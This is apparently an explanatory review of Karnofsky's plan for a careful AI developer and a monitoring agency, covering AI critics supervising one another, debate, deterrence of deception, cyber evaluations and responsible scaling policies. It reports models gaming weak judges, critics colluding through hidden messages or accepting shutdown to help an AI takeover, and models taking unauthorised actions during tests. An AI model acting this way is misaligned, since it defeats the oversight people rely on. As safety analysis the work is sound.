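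Limited systems might be able to do a lot of safety research, but they might also be good at making AI more powerful, and the company would have to choose between the two uses. Karnofsky also expected unlimited systems to eventually be more useful, so competition would push companies to drop the limits.

Another way to limit a system is to reward it for its plans rather than their results. If Magma wanted to make money, the system would write a plan, and its reward would depend on whether people found the plan sensible, not on how much money the plan later made. The system would therefore get no reward for secretly breaking into a bank. It could still try to manipulate the person reading the plan, but Karnofsky thought this would be much easier to watch for than manipulation out in the world.

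Lifland doubted that the method would make it much harder for an AI to fool a reader, because readers can check less of the work as tasks get more advanced, and the training rewards plans that look good whether or not they are. He also expected the method to make AI systems much less capable, because a lot of skilled thinking relies on intuitions that are hard to break into steps. He didn't think a million chess players rated 1500 could be organised into a team that would beat one player rated 2800. He was more hopeful about using the method with weaker AI on simpler tasks, where spelling out the steps sometimes improves performance.

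Some evidence supports that exception. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Lightman and colleagues that, in mathematics, supervising the steps of a solution can work better than supervising only the result.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with rewards that depended on a weaker model's approval. The Gemini model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its best accuracy on new problems was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when an automatic check of the answers set the reward. This supports Lifland's worry that a system can learn to exploit a weaker judge's approval. It doesn't directly test rewards for sensible plans, because the judge only decided whether the final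 answer was correct.

### AI checks and balances

Karnofsky thought a central part of Magma's approach should be to have AI systems supervise each other. Some would look for deception in other systems' plans, and others would find and patch security holes. The supervision would improve as AI improved. A supervising AI wouldn't have to be better than humans at everything as long as it noticed the same opportunities for deception as the system it was supervising, and a similar AI probably would.

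The supervisors might collude with the systems they supervise. Suppose an AI proposes a plan that would lead to AI taking control. A critic detects this, but also predicts that if it stays quiet, the AI systems in charge afterwards might recreate it and give it a large reward. The two might coordinate through hidden messages, or they might not need to communicate if they already have the same goal.

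This is the main reason indexical goals matter. A critic that wants reward only for itself will probably do best by exposing the plan and collecting reward now. A critic that wants AI systems in general to receive as much reward as possible might sacrifice its own reward, or even accept being shut down, to help the plan succeed. Karnofsky didn't know which kind of goal AI systems would tend to develop, and considered the danger of collusion a major open question.

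His main remedy was to vary the critics so that they would find it harder to coordinate. Magma could use critics of different sizes, give them different incentives, and withhold random facts from some of them. It could train some to give a warning only when they were very confident, so that even one warning would be worth acting on. Less reliable critics would still be useful in large numbers, since Magma could be more careful when more of them objected. Even colluding critics would probably reveal some real security flaws, because they would earn rewards for doing so.

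Lifland and Siegmann suggest further measures, such as making critics compete for a fixed reward and promising to shut them down after each task. But AI systems might cooperate without any communication for Magma to intercept if they have non-indexical goals (goals that don't refer to the system holding them) and each treats its own choice as evidence of what all the others will choose. In that case, the only measure that looked promising to Lifland and Siegmann was limiting the systems' abilities.

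### Can people judge the disputes?

When one AI accuses another of deception, a person has to decide which is right, perhaps with AI assistance, until Magma has an AI it can trust. Karnofsky feared that AI systems might find arguments that persuade people whether or not they are true, or that the disputes might be too hard to follow. He noted that many disputes nobody could settle would at least be good evidence of serious misalignment.

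Lifland and Siegmann were more pessimistic. They pointed out that the original theoretical case for AI debate assumed that human judges reason perfectly, and cited research showing that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They thought debate might still suit some questions, but doubted that it reliably leads to the truth.

More recent experiments are somewhat encouraging. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is from worse than chance to slightly better, since there were only two answers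 to choose from. Hearing from a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. Combining the judges' decisions in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed answers and acted as the critic, while the weaker one judged. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, and made no clear difference in the other two.

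The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so long exchanges may be unnecessary.

Kenton and colleagues also used debate in training. Their Gemini model learned to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions, and as critic it earned more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer than without a critic. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to the accuracy reached by training with automatic checks.

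But without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem here, but left the critic less room to explain complicated errors.

A model would attack its own solutions, which is mildly reassuring about collusion, but nothing in the experiment indicated to the critic that staying quiet would be rewarded later. The experiment also used questions with known answers, so the judge's mistakes could be detected. Magma would need debate most for questions where nobody could check whether the judge was wrong.

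### Would a small chance of detection deter deception?

Karnofsky argued that checks and balances could help without being perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile. Suppose that, compared with honest work, a system gains 1 point if it deceives people successfully and loses 20 if they catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the average gain from deception is (1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 1 − 21*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

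Lifland and Siegmann thought this result would be hard to achieve in practice, partly because supervisors also make false accusations. If they wrongly penalise honest work 2% of the time, honesty costs the system an average of 0.4 points, which makes deception relatively more attractive. With a gain of *G* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, the chance of detection has to exceed (*G* + 20*f*)/(*G* + 20). The penalty is still 20 in each of these examples:

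| Gain from deception | False-alarm rate | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 98% |

Heavier penalties can't solve this on their own. If supervisors flag honest work as often as deceptive work, deception remains the better strategy however large the penalty. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, honest work also loses an average of 2 points, so a system that normally scores less than that would do better to refuse every task.

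Supervisors may also overestimate how much deception they catch. Lifland and Siegmann imagine supervisors who double a penalty because they think they detect half of all cases, when they detect only 5%. If undetected deception gains 1 point and detected deception loses 2, deception would lose half a point on average at the detection rate they expect, but it gains 0.85 at the real one. They also object that a system may not care about reward at all, in which case this calculation may not describe its choices.

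The last row of the table is the most worrying for Magma, since control of the world might be worth far more to a system than anything it could gain by cheating on a task. Raising the penalty to 20,000 would bring the required detection rate back down to 4.8%, but with 2% false alarms, a system working honestly would then lose an average of 400 points per task. A small chance of detection may therefore deter a lot of everyday cheating without deterring a takeover. Magma also couldn't impose any penalty after a successful takeover, so it would have to catch the system beforehand.

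## What a careful leading company and a monitoring agency would do

Even if Magma made its own systems safe, another company could still cause a catastrophe by deploying a dangerous one. In his deployment analysis, Karnofsky considers what Magma should do about that. He adds a second fictional organisation, IAIA (International AI Agency), which tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and tries to stop the dangerous ones. He based the name on the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

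IAIA could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. In most of the analysis, it relies mainly on its reputation. It has hired very good people, it argues well for its recommendations, and governments generally follow them by default. Laws might help governments act faster, for example if the US Congress authorised the president in advance to act on IAIA's formal recommendations. Karnofsky wanted the agency to be adaptable, so he didn't give it fixed rules for responding to particular events.

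### Three phases, and no moment when alignment is "solved"

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases, though he expects the boundaries to be blurry. In Phase 1, nobody has a transformative AI system that is reliably aligned. Magma may be close to building a transformative system, or may have one that it doesn't trust enough to release. Phase 2 begins when Magma has a transformative system that is reliably aligned, but less careful developers could still deploy dangerous ones. Phase 3 begins when the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere, and the main dangers come from people using AI that works as they intend.

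Karnofsky doesn't think there is a single alignment problem that somebody solves once. He therefore dislikes saying that Phase 2 begins when Magma has solved the alignment problem, though he offers that simpler description to readers who find it more familiar. A company can take enough precautions to make a catastrophe very unlikely for a specific system in a specific use. It can then use that system to work out precautions for a more capable one, which will have its own alignment problem. Some systems may be very easy to align but too weak to matter.

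If Magma has made one system safe for one set of uses, it can lose that safety by building a more powerful model or giving the old one new responsibilities. A company that thought it had solved alignment would have less reason to check whether its systems were still safe.

### Phase 1: before anyone has a powerful system they can trust

Magma's main job in Phase 1 is to align its systems, using the techniques in the last section. It also needs much stronger security than most businesses have, because hackers might steal its systems or the systems themselves might exploit weak security to escape its control. It should look for deals with competitors that make it easier for everyone to be careful.

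Karnofsky also wanted Magma to produce "public goods", meaning knowledge that helps every developer reduce the risk. Magma might demonstrate an AI manipulating its supervisors or exploiting a security hole. It could also usefully show a system passing up an opportunity that people had expected it to take. If the danger turned out to be low, careful companies could move faster, and he would rather have them in the lead.

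IAIA monitors how close each major project is to transformative AI, what precautions its developers are taking and how they are testing their systems. Companies might agree to this monitoring, or the law might require it. If a company isn't careful enough, IAIA can criticise it or offer it an incentive to improve. For example, IAIA's endorsement might help a company recruit good people, and suppliers of computing power might favour companies that have it. If that fails, IAIA can recommend that governments penalise the company or shut it down. It also shares safety lessons between companies and helps them make deals.

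Karnofsky didn't expect commercial pressure to produce much of this. Companies have a strong incentive to make AI safe enough to sell, but making it safe from catastrophe may take much more work, and of a different kind. He thought that people should arguably have started working towards something like IAIA by 2022. They first needed to work out how to monitor AI projects and tell whether a system was dangerous, rather than campaign for a regulator. They also needed experience in collecting sensitive information from rival companies and turning it into advice.

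### What to publish, share or withhold

Magma should publish information that makes everyone safer, such as safety techniques that have worked, warnings about security holes, and general evidence that misaligned AI is a real danger. It should keep other information secret, above all anything that would let an outsider run its systems.

The difficult cases are in between, such as a demonstration that an AI can do something dangerous. It also shows how powerful the AI is, which may encourage a reckless developer to race harder or suggest which abilities to aim for. Karnofsky wanted Magma to share such information with cautious developers without necessarily making it public. He left open how Magma should decide who counts as cautious. He thought companies should practise making these decisions early instead of adopting a rule of publishing everything or nothing, though he expected their first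 attempts to be clumsy.

Magma's most dangerous secret is its systems' weights, the numbers that training produces. Training is very expensive, but anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the system relatively cheaply. Theft would defeat the plan, which depends on careful developers having the best systems and using their lead to make them safe. A thief would get the same capabilities at once and might have none of Magma's caution. If Magma hadn't finished its safety work, the thief would also have a powerful system that Magma didn't yet trust.

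The longer Magma waits, the more opportunities others have to steal from it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 3% chance each month that somebody steals the weights. The chance of theft is then about 17% over a six-month delay and 52% over 24 months. If better security cut the monthly chance to 1%, those figures would fall to about 6% and 21%. Magma therefore can't benefit much from a long lead unless its security is good.

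Karnofsky doubted that a company with ordinary commercial security could resist a foreign state's hackers, but he thought imperfect security could still help a great deal. If a theft takes months to carry out, Magma has those months to work on safety. The thief may also need the surrounding software and some knowledge of how Magma uses the system. The threat of retaliation might also deter the thief.

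### Phase 2: releasing safe AI as a defence

Once Magma has a powerful system that it trusts, it should release the system quickly, before less careful developers catch up. Karnofsky calls this defensive deployment. How much Magma needs to trust the system first depends on how the action risk compares with the inaction risk.

The most direct use of Magma's AI is to find and patch security holes before a misaligned system or a hacker can exploit them. Magma could sell this as a product or give it away, and IAIA might be able to require security checks and patches, including for government systems.

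Magma could also use its AI to search public data, and data from its own products, for signs of misaligned systems that are already active. It could then expose these systems and help obstruct them. If IAIA had enough authority, it could require organisations to let monitoring AIs watch for dangerous systems and perhaps interfere with them. Karnofsky admitted that the details could be hard to work out. One difficulty is that the monitors would have access to many computers, so a hidden fault in the monitors could be disastrous.

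Safe AI can also help by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. An escaped misaligned system needs money and allies, which are harder to get if equally capable safe systems are competing with it. The same competition makes it harder for reckless developers to make money. Magma and IAIA might offer the best products only to countries that allow inspections, which would give governments a reason to cooperate.

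Finally, Magma would use its safe systems to help build and align more capable ones. The systems could also do safety research and advise Magma and IAIA on strategy. A small lead could grow this way, because people would trust the safe systems, use them widely and pay for them, and the money and the systems' research would keep careful developers ahead. IAIA could raise its standards as methods improved. For example, it might require any system above a certain capability level to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developers had used the best known techniques.

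*Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for a careful developer also called Magma, sets a more modest target for this step. Magma only has to build an AI researcher that can finish the job of building safe superhuman AI as well as people could have. This AI would have to be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them accountable, and at least as capable in ways that matter for safety, such as anticipating how its work would affect society. It seems reasonable to compare the AI with real people rather than with perfection, but Magma would still need to establish that the AI was trustworthy, which its tests can't easily show.

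Magma and IAIA would also need to prevent people from misusing aligned systems. Karnofsky discussed this only briefly. He suggested keeping the most capable systems under the jurisdiction of governments that wouldn't use them for totalitarian ends, and designing AI to refuse dangerous requests. One researcher told him it might be relatively easy to train an AI to refuse. But it also seemed easy for somebody else to undo that training, which is another reason to protect the weights.

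### How the defence could fail

Karnofsky gives three ways the plan could fail. Safety methods may become less effective as AI becomes more capable, which would make it hard for careful developers to keep their lead. Attack may be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even if safe ones have several times their resources. Or dangerous developers may invest more and pull ahead.

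Relying on each generation of AI to align the next is especially worrying because errors can accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of being as trustworthy as the one before, the chance that nothing had gone wrong would be about 77% after five generations and 60% after ten. The real odds could be better, since a trustworthy system might catch faults in its successor, or worse, since the successor would be more capable than the system checking it.

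### Drastic measures

In Phase 1 or Phase 2, Magma or IAIA might conclude that someone was about to deploy a catastrophic system and that milder measures wouldn't prevent it. Karnofsky thought IAIA might then advise governments around the world, or order them if it had the authority, to suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military intervention. He noted that governments had suppressed dangerous technologies before, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer.

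These precedents are less encouraging than they seem. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but nine countries have them, and a single exception to limits on AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Chlorofluorocarbons were easier to give up because industry had substitutes. A government that gave up powerful AI would have none, and would have to trust that its rivals had given it up too.

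A warning could also backfire, because a government that learns how powerful AI is about to become may decide to deploy it before anyone else does. Karnofsky therefore wanted the people who approached governments to already have good relationships with them and know how to avoid provoking that reaction. He also mentioned designing AI chips so that outsiders could monitor their use or even shut them down.

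If Magma's systems could invent advanced surveillance, weapons or methods of persuasion, governments might use these to enforce a ban. Karnofsky hoped that only systems very likely to be safe would do such work. But his last resort, knowingly using a risky system because others are about to deploy theirs, could apply here too. Besides a company's bias towards trusting its own AI, another reason to be wary is that Magma would be using a system it couldn't vouch for to develop weapons or run surveillance, where a system with a hidden aim could do the most harm.

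### Phase 3: when people are the main danger

By Phase 3, the world might be hardly recognisable. Karnofsky expected some people and governments to try to use advanced technology to seize power and make a bad world permanent. If several of them had a realistic chance of dominating the world, a company like Magma might help a beneficial coalition win and lobby it to govern well. IAIA might try to broker an enforceable compromise, if its mandate extended that far, perhaps with different groups governing different parts of the world.

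Alternatively, the world might still have many powerful governments that mostly respected each other's borders. In that case, Karnofsky wanted companies to focus on making people more capable and more inclined to care about the good of all beings. He hoped that giving people more options would lead to moral progress, as it arguably has in the past, but he didn't think this was guaranteed. Digital people, for example, could make the world much better or much worse, depending on how they were introduced.

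### The two success stories

The plan works in both of Karnofsky's success stories, whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. In his most optimistic scenarios, careful developers have the most advanced systems and enough time to make them safe before careless developers deploy anything comparable. He thought testing was extremely important and easy to get wrong. He also thought prospects were much better if Magma's systems passed the key safety tests on the first try.

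Passing on the first try matters because a pass is weaker evidence if Magma had to retrain the system to get it. Magma would then need new tests that it hadn't trained against, and devising them would use up part of its lead.

The speed of progress affects which part of the plan is hardest. If progress is gradual, Magma can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems, but its rivals will probably have similar systems throughout, so Magma will depend heavily on their cooperation. If progress is sudden, Magma may briefly be far ahead of everyone, but it will have to decide whether to trust a very powerful system without having used anything much like it.

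### What if Magma or IAIA isn't good?

Karnofsky assumes throughout that Magma and IAIA are both doing what they can to achieve a good outcome for humanity, and that each believes this about the other. He calls this a relatively rosy setup and uses it to find out which strategies might be possible. He thinks the two might trust each other less in reality. Magma might then have to rely on steps that don't need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might have to treat Magma as an adversary.

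Much of the plan would be alarming without this assumption. Magma decides which rivals are careful enough to receive its research. It may offer its best products only to approved countries, and its AI searches for dangerous activity by others. Its partner can ask governments to threaten force. A company that wrongly believed its intentions were good could justify all of these steps.

Karnofsky answered that the plan generally aims to make advanced technology safe and widely available while leaving the same governments in charge of the same people. He thought improving those governments was a job for the world as a whole, not for Magma or its AI, and he also left the use of force to governments. These limits would matter in Phases 1 and 2, but they are hard to reconcile with his suggestion that Magma might help a coalition dominate the world in Phase 3. He had earlier warned that people in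 the competition frame are too sure which side is good, and Magma would be making the same judgment about its coalition with far more power to act on it.

*Introducing Plan A*, a more recent scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumes goodwill from governments rather than companies. In it, the US president is a "hypothetical wise statesman" who proposes regulating AI jointly with China, and China agrees. Such a regime could do much of IAIA's work without anyone having to trust a single company, but it would still require wise leaders to be in office at the right time.

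### Deploying whichever system is best aligned

Lifland and Siegmann suggest that Magma shouldn't insist on deploying its own system, and that leading companies could agree to deploy whichever system proved best aligned. Alignment is a matter of degree and depends partly on luck, since a company may happen to trust the right line of research. So the company that invests most in safety may not end up with the safest AI.

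In Lifland and Siegmann's example, one company has a 10% chance of building an AI that could safely be in full control of the future, and another has a 4% chance. They suppose that in more than half of all cases, the first company will be less than 4% confident in its finished system after testing it. In those cases, it should prefer to give the other company a chance, even though it looked like the better choice before the tests.

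To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 20% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems like the first company's, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. The test fails 10 of the aligned systems and 720 of the misaligned ones, so a system that fails has only about a 1.4% chance (10 in 730) of being aligned. The first company's system would fail 73% of the time, and the company would then prefer the other's untested system.

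However, the second company should test its system too. If it uses the same test and the results are independent, both systems will fail about 56% of the time, and it would then be best to deploy neither. Otherwise, the companies could deploy the first system if it passes, and the second if only the second passes. The chance of deploying an aligned system would then be about 12%, up from 9% if they used only the first company's system, and only if it passed. But the chance of deploying a misaligned one would also rise, from 18% to 32%.

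On these figures, switching to the second system is a good idea only if waiting is very dangerous. The larger benefit comes from not deploying a system that has failed its test. If the first company deployed its system anyway, it would have a 90% chance of releasing a misaligned one. An agreement of this kind should therefore allow for the possibility that no system is good enough.

Lifland and Siegmann expected companies to find it difficult to hold back, because being the one to deploy would bring so much prestige. They suggested trying to make holding back prestigious instead, and thought Karnofsky probably didn't disagree. But their approach requires tests that can tell aligned systems from misaligned ones.

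### Can attackers win when they are outnumbered?

The plan for Phase 2 assumes that a large majority of safe systems can contain a few dangerous ones. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety writer, has argued that this may be false. As Karnofsky understood him, Byrnes assumed that there are fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction, and that only draconian and frightening measures could stop them. If so, safe systems could fail to contain the dangerous ones even if they far outnumbered them.

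*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes one reason for this, the "many-to-one" problem. Defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker has to succeed against only one, and the paper argues that this is why attackers have often won historically. Karnofsky read history differently. Capable people who want to cause widespread destruction, even at great cost to themselves, occasionally turn up, but they don't seem to have succeeded. People who have done enormous damage have mostly done so by building a following or controlling a government.

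These two views of history are compatible, because succeeding in one attack is much easier than destroying civilisation. Suppose a network has 100 security flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders fix 95 of them, the attacker still has a 67% chance of getting in. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20%. But the attacker has the many-to-one problem if a takeover requires ten such attacks and a single failure would alert the defenders in time. Even with a 67% chance of success in each attack, the whole plan would have only about a 2% chance of working.

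This is much less comforting if one success is enough, as it might be for someone releasing an engineered virus. Karnofsky had two replies. If safe AI systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, a small number of human survivors might be able to stop the misaligned systems from taking over. Misaligned AI would also be less likely to attack if it probably couldn't achieve its aims in the end. Both are reasons to doubt that AI would take control, but they don't rule out a disaster that kills most people. The second reply also doesn't apply to a terrorist whose aim is destruction.

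Karnofsky thought Byrnes's concerns were good but not decisive. He also noted that Byrnes seemed to assume that aligning AI would be very difficult and expensive. If it is cheap, many more developers will have safe systems, and there will be fewer dangerous ones to defend against. The dispute also affects policy, because good defences would reduce the need for global agreements to pause AI.

### The cyber record of 2026

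Computer security offers the best test of these hopes so far, because AI is already good at finding flaws that attackers could exploit and defenders could fix. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old, and withheld the model from the public. It started Project Glasswing, which let participating technology companies use the model to find and fix such flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The project closely resembles the patching in Karnofsky's plan.

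The defenders' head start didn't last long. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model then reached a similar level. AISI thought these abilities were increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a rival can develop them without trying to, and withholding one company's model won't keep them from attackers for long.

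In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's cyber evaluations, and by 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautioned that the narrowing didn't show whether open models would match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, open models matched the best models from four months earlier, but were still about seven months behind on the 32-step attack. Long attempts at such attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model wasn't necessarily as good.

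On these figures, defenders with early access may have roughly four to seven months before anyone can download a comparable model, which nobody can recall once people have copied it. That time is probably enough for a large software company to fix the most serious flaws in its software, but less likely to be enough for every hospital and water company to install the fixes.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, whose designers had planned its security against likely attacks and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its last attempt, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a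 Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

The test was easier for the models because their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. It measured how well AI attacks a network that doesn't respond. Karnofsky's plan depends on how well AI attackers do against defenders who have AI of their own, and the test provides no evidence about that.

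Results on real software and hardware were also less one-sided. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI still couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI tested its safeguards and security controls further before releasing Astra.

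*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. According to Infosecurity Magazine, AISI had given similar advice after testing Mythos Preview, urging organisations to strengthen their basic security and consider using AI to protect their systems. Such advice helps only if organisations follow it, and better AI can do only part of that work for them.

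Companies are also using AI for defence before they can meet Karnofsky's condition for Phase 2, that the system be reliably aligned. In AISI's July exercise, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. It may still be right to give such models to defenders, since attackers will soon have similar ones. But a defender who lets one act on a hospital's network also takes some action risk.

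## Standards, monitoring and agreements between developers

IAIA could do little without rules to enforce and governments willing to back it, and neither existed when Karnofsky invented the agency. *Racing through a minefield* outlines how both might come about, starting with steps companies could take on their own.

### From tests to treaties

Researchers would develop reasonable tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous. The leading companies would then promise not to build or deploy a system the tests showed to be dangerous. Newer companies would feel pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Governments would later write similar rules into laws and enforceable treaties. Governments would also look for projects that used huge amounts of computing power without explaining their safety practices, and might stop them with sanctions, cyberattacks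 or even military force.

Each step relies on the one before it. A company can't keep a promise about dangerous systems without some way to recognise those systems. Newcomers will feel little pressure to make the promise until several leading companies have made it and refusing looks odd. Karnofsky thought governments prefer to copy what already works and hire the people who do it, so lawmakers would need companies and auditors who already have some practice. A government that wants other countries to comply needs rules of its own and a way to find out who is breaking them.

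In 2023 Karnofsky gave an example of such a test. If an AI seemed able to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help, its developer couldn't deploy it, or train anything much larger, without strong evidence that it was secure and aligned. He expected the first standards to be easy to get around, with lenient auditors and no penalty for a company that dropped out except having to admit it. He thought even this would help, because companies would find it more painful to release a model they couldn't show to be safe. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he argued that standards should appeal to people whatever AI risk they worry about, since developers would at least have to measure a risk before taking it.

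Karnofsky thought the last step could be taken without waiting for treaties. The United States has imposed rules on other countries through influence, threats and cyberattacks. That might work against a small country with one dangerous project, but it is much harder to imagine it working against China, which has nuclear weapons and an AI industry only months behind America's.

The main attraction of law is that it applies to everyone. If safety work takes 10% more effort, a company that does it alone falls behind, but no company falls behind for doing it if they all have to. For example, the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut several pollutants from new cars by about 90%, and after some delays most cars had catalytic converters. These made cars more expensive, but no carmaker could undercut the others by leaving them out.

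Inspectors can measure a car's exhaust, and Volkswagen still cheated for years. Nobody has an equally direct way to measure whether an AI would seize power. AI standards can also tolerate less cheating than the Clean Air Act can, because a car that breaks the rules does limited harm before somebody notices.

### Deals between companies

Karnofsky suggested that two companies that would both rather be careful could make deals without waiting for a law, ranging from sharing safety research to a full merger. Each company might also let the other's AI monitor its projects for signs of danger, ideally with the AI passing on only what was relevant. OpenAI made an unusually bold offer of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

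One reader of the minefield post proposed that leading companies buy stakes in each other, as Toyota has in Subaru. The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how much this might help. Suppose two companies each own 30% of the other and care only about money. The winner's other shareholders keep 70% of the prize, and the loser gets 30%. Losing is then worth three sevenths as much as winning, so enmity in the model is 4/7 instead of 1. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12.5% if neither company knows anyone's capability, but only from 67% to about 46% if capabilities are public. AI companies know a lot about each other, so the smaller improvement seems more realistic.

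Antitrust law makes many of these deals difficult. In the United States, competitors generally can't agree to restrict competition, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court didn't accept this as a defence. AI companies that agreed to delay their products could make much the same argument, and a court could reject it too.

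This suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement between competitors can suppress safety as easily as promote it, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. Mergers and large cross-holdings would also concentrate power. Sharing safety research should be much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. Companies would probably need a law that required them to slow products down or exempted them from antitrust law if they agreed to do so.

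### Are public promises hard to break?

Karnofsky argued that once a company has publicly promised not to build something, employees who want to build it anyway will find it hard to do so. His example was Google's 2018 pledge not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

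Responsible scaling policies, a kind of promise that Karnofsky helped to invent, are the better test of his claim. He worked on them in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A company with such a policy lists abilities that would make its AI too dangerous without particular safeguards. For example, if its AI could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make it hard for users to get around the AI's refusals.

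In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that sufficiently advanced AI would present enormous risks. He would have paused AI development worldwide if it had been up to him, but he saw responsible scaling policies as a good compromise with people who were less worried. Those people might agree that a pause would be right under certain conditions, which might lead to regulation. His paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form of such commitments, in which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and will delay its work if necessary. The paper also suggests an escape clause for a company that is about to be overtaken by a less careful rival.

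Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks, so the pressure on other developers seems to have worked as Karnofsky hoped. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

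### Why Anthropic changed its policy

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the tests were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But these results didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also complained that governments had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and it thought that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for future models. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

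Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, pushed for the change for about a year, and led the work on the new version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that he was not at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments.

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's old policy was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, which would set the company back greatly and bring little visible public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't crossed these thresholds, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions. He thought some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause as an opportunity.

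Karnofsky expects AI companies to spend a long time unable to show either that their systems are safe or that they are dangerous. If a company has to pause as soon as it can't show safety, it will have nothing very alarming to show anyone else, and competitors and politicians may decide that it is raising a false alarm. If it waits until the danger is obvious, its pause will be more persuasive but may come too late.

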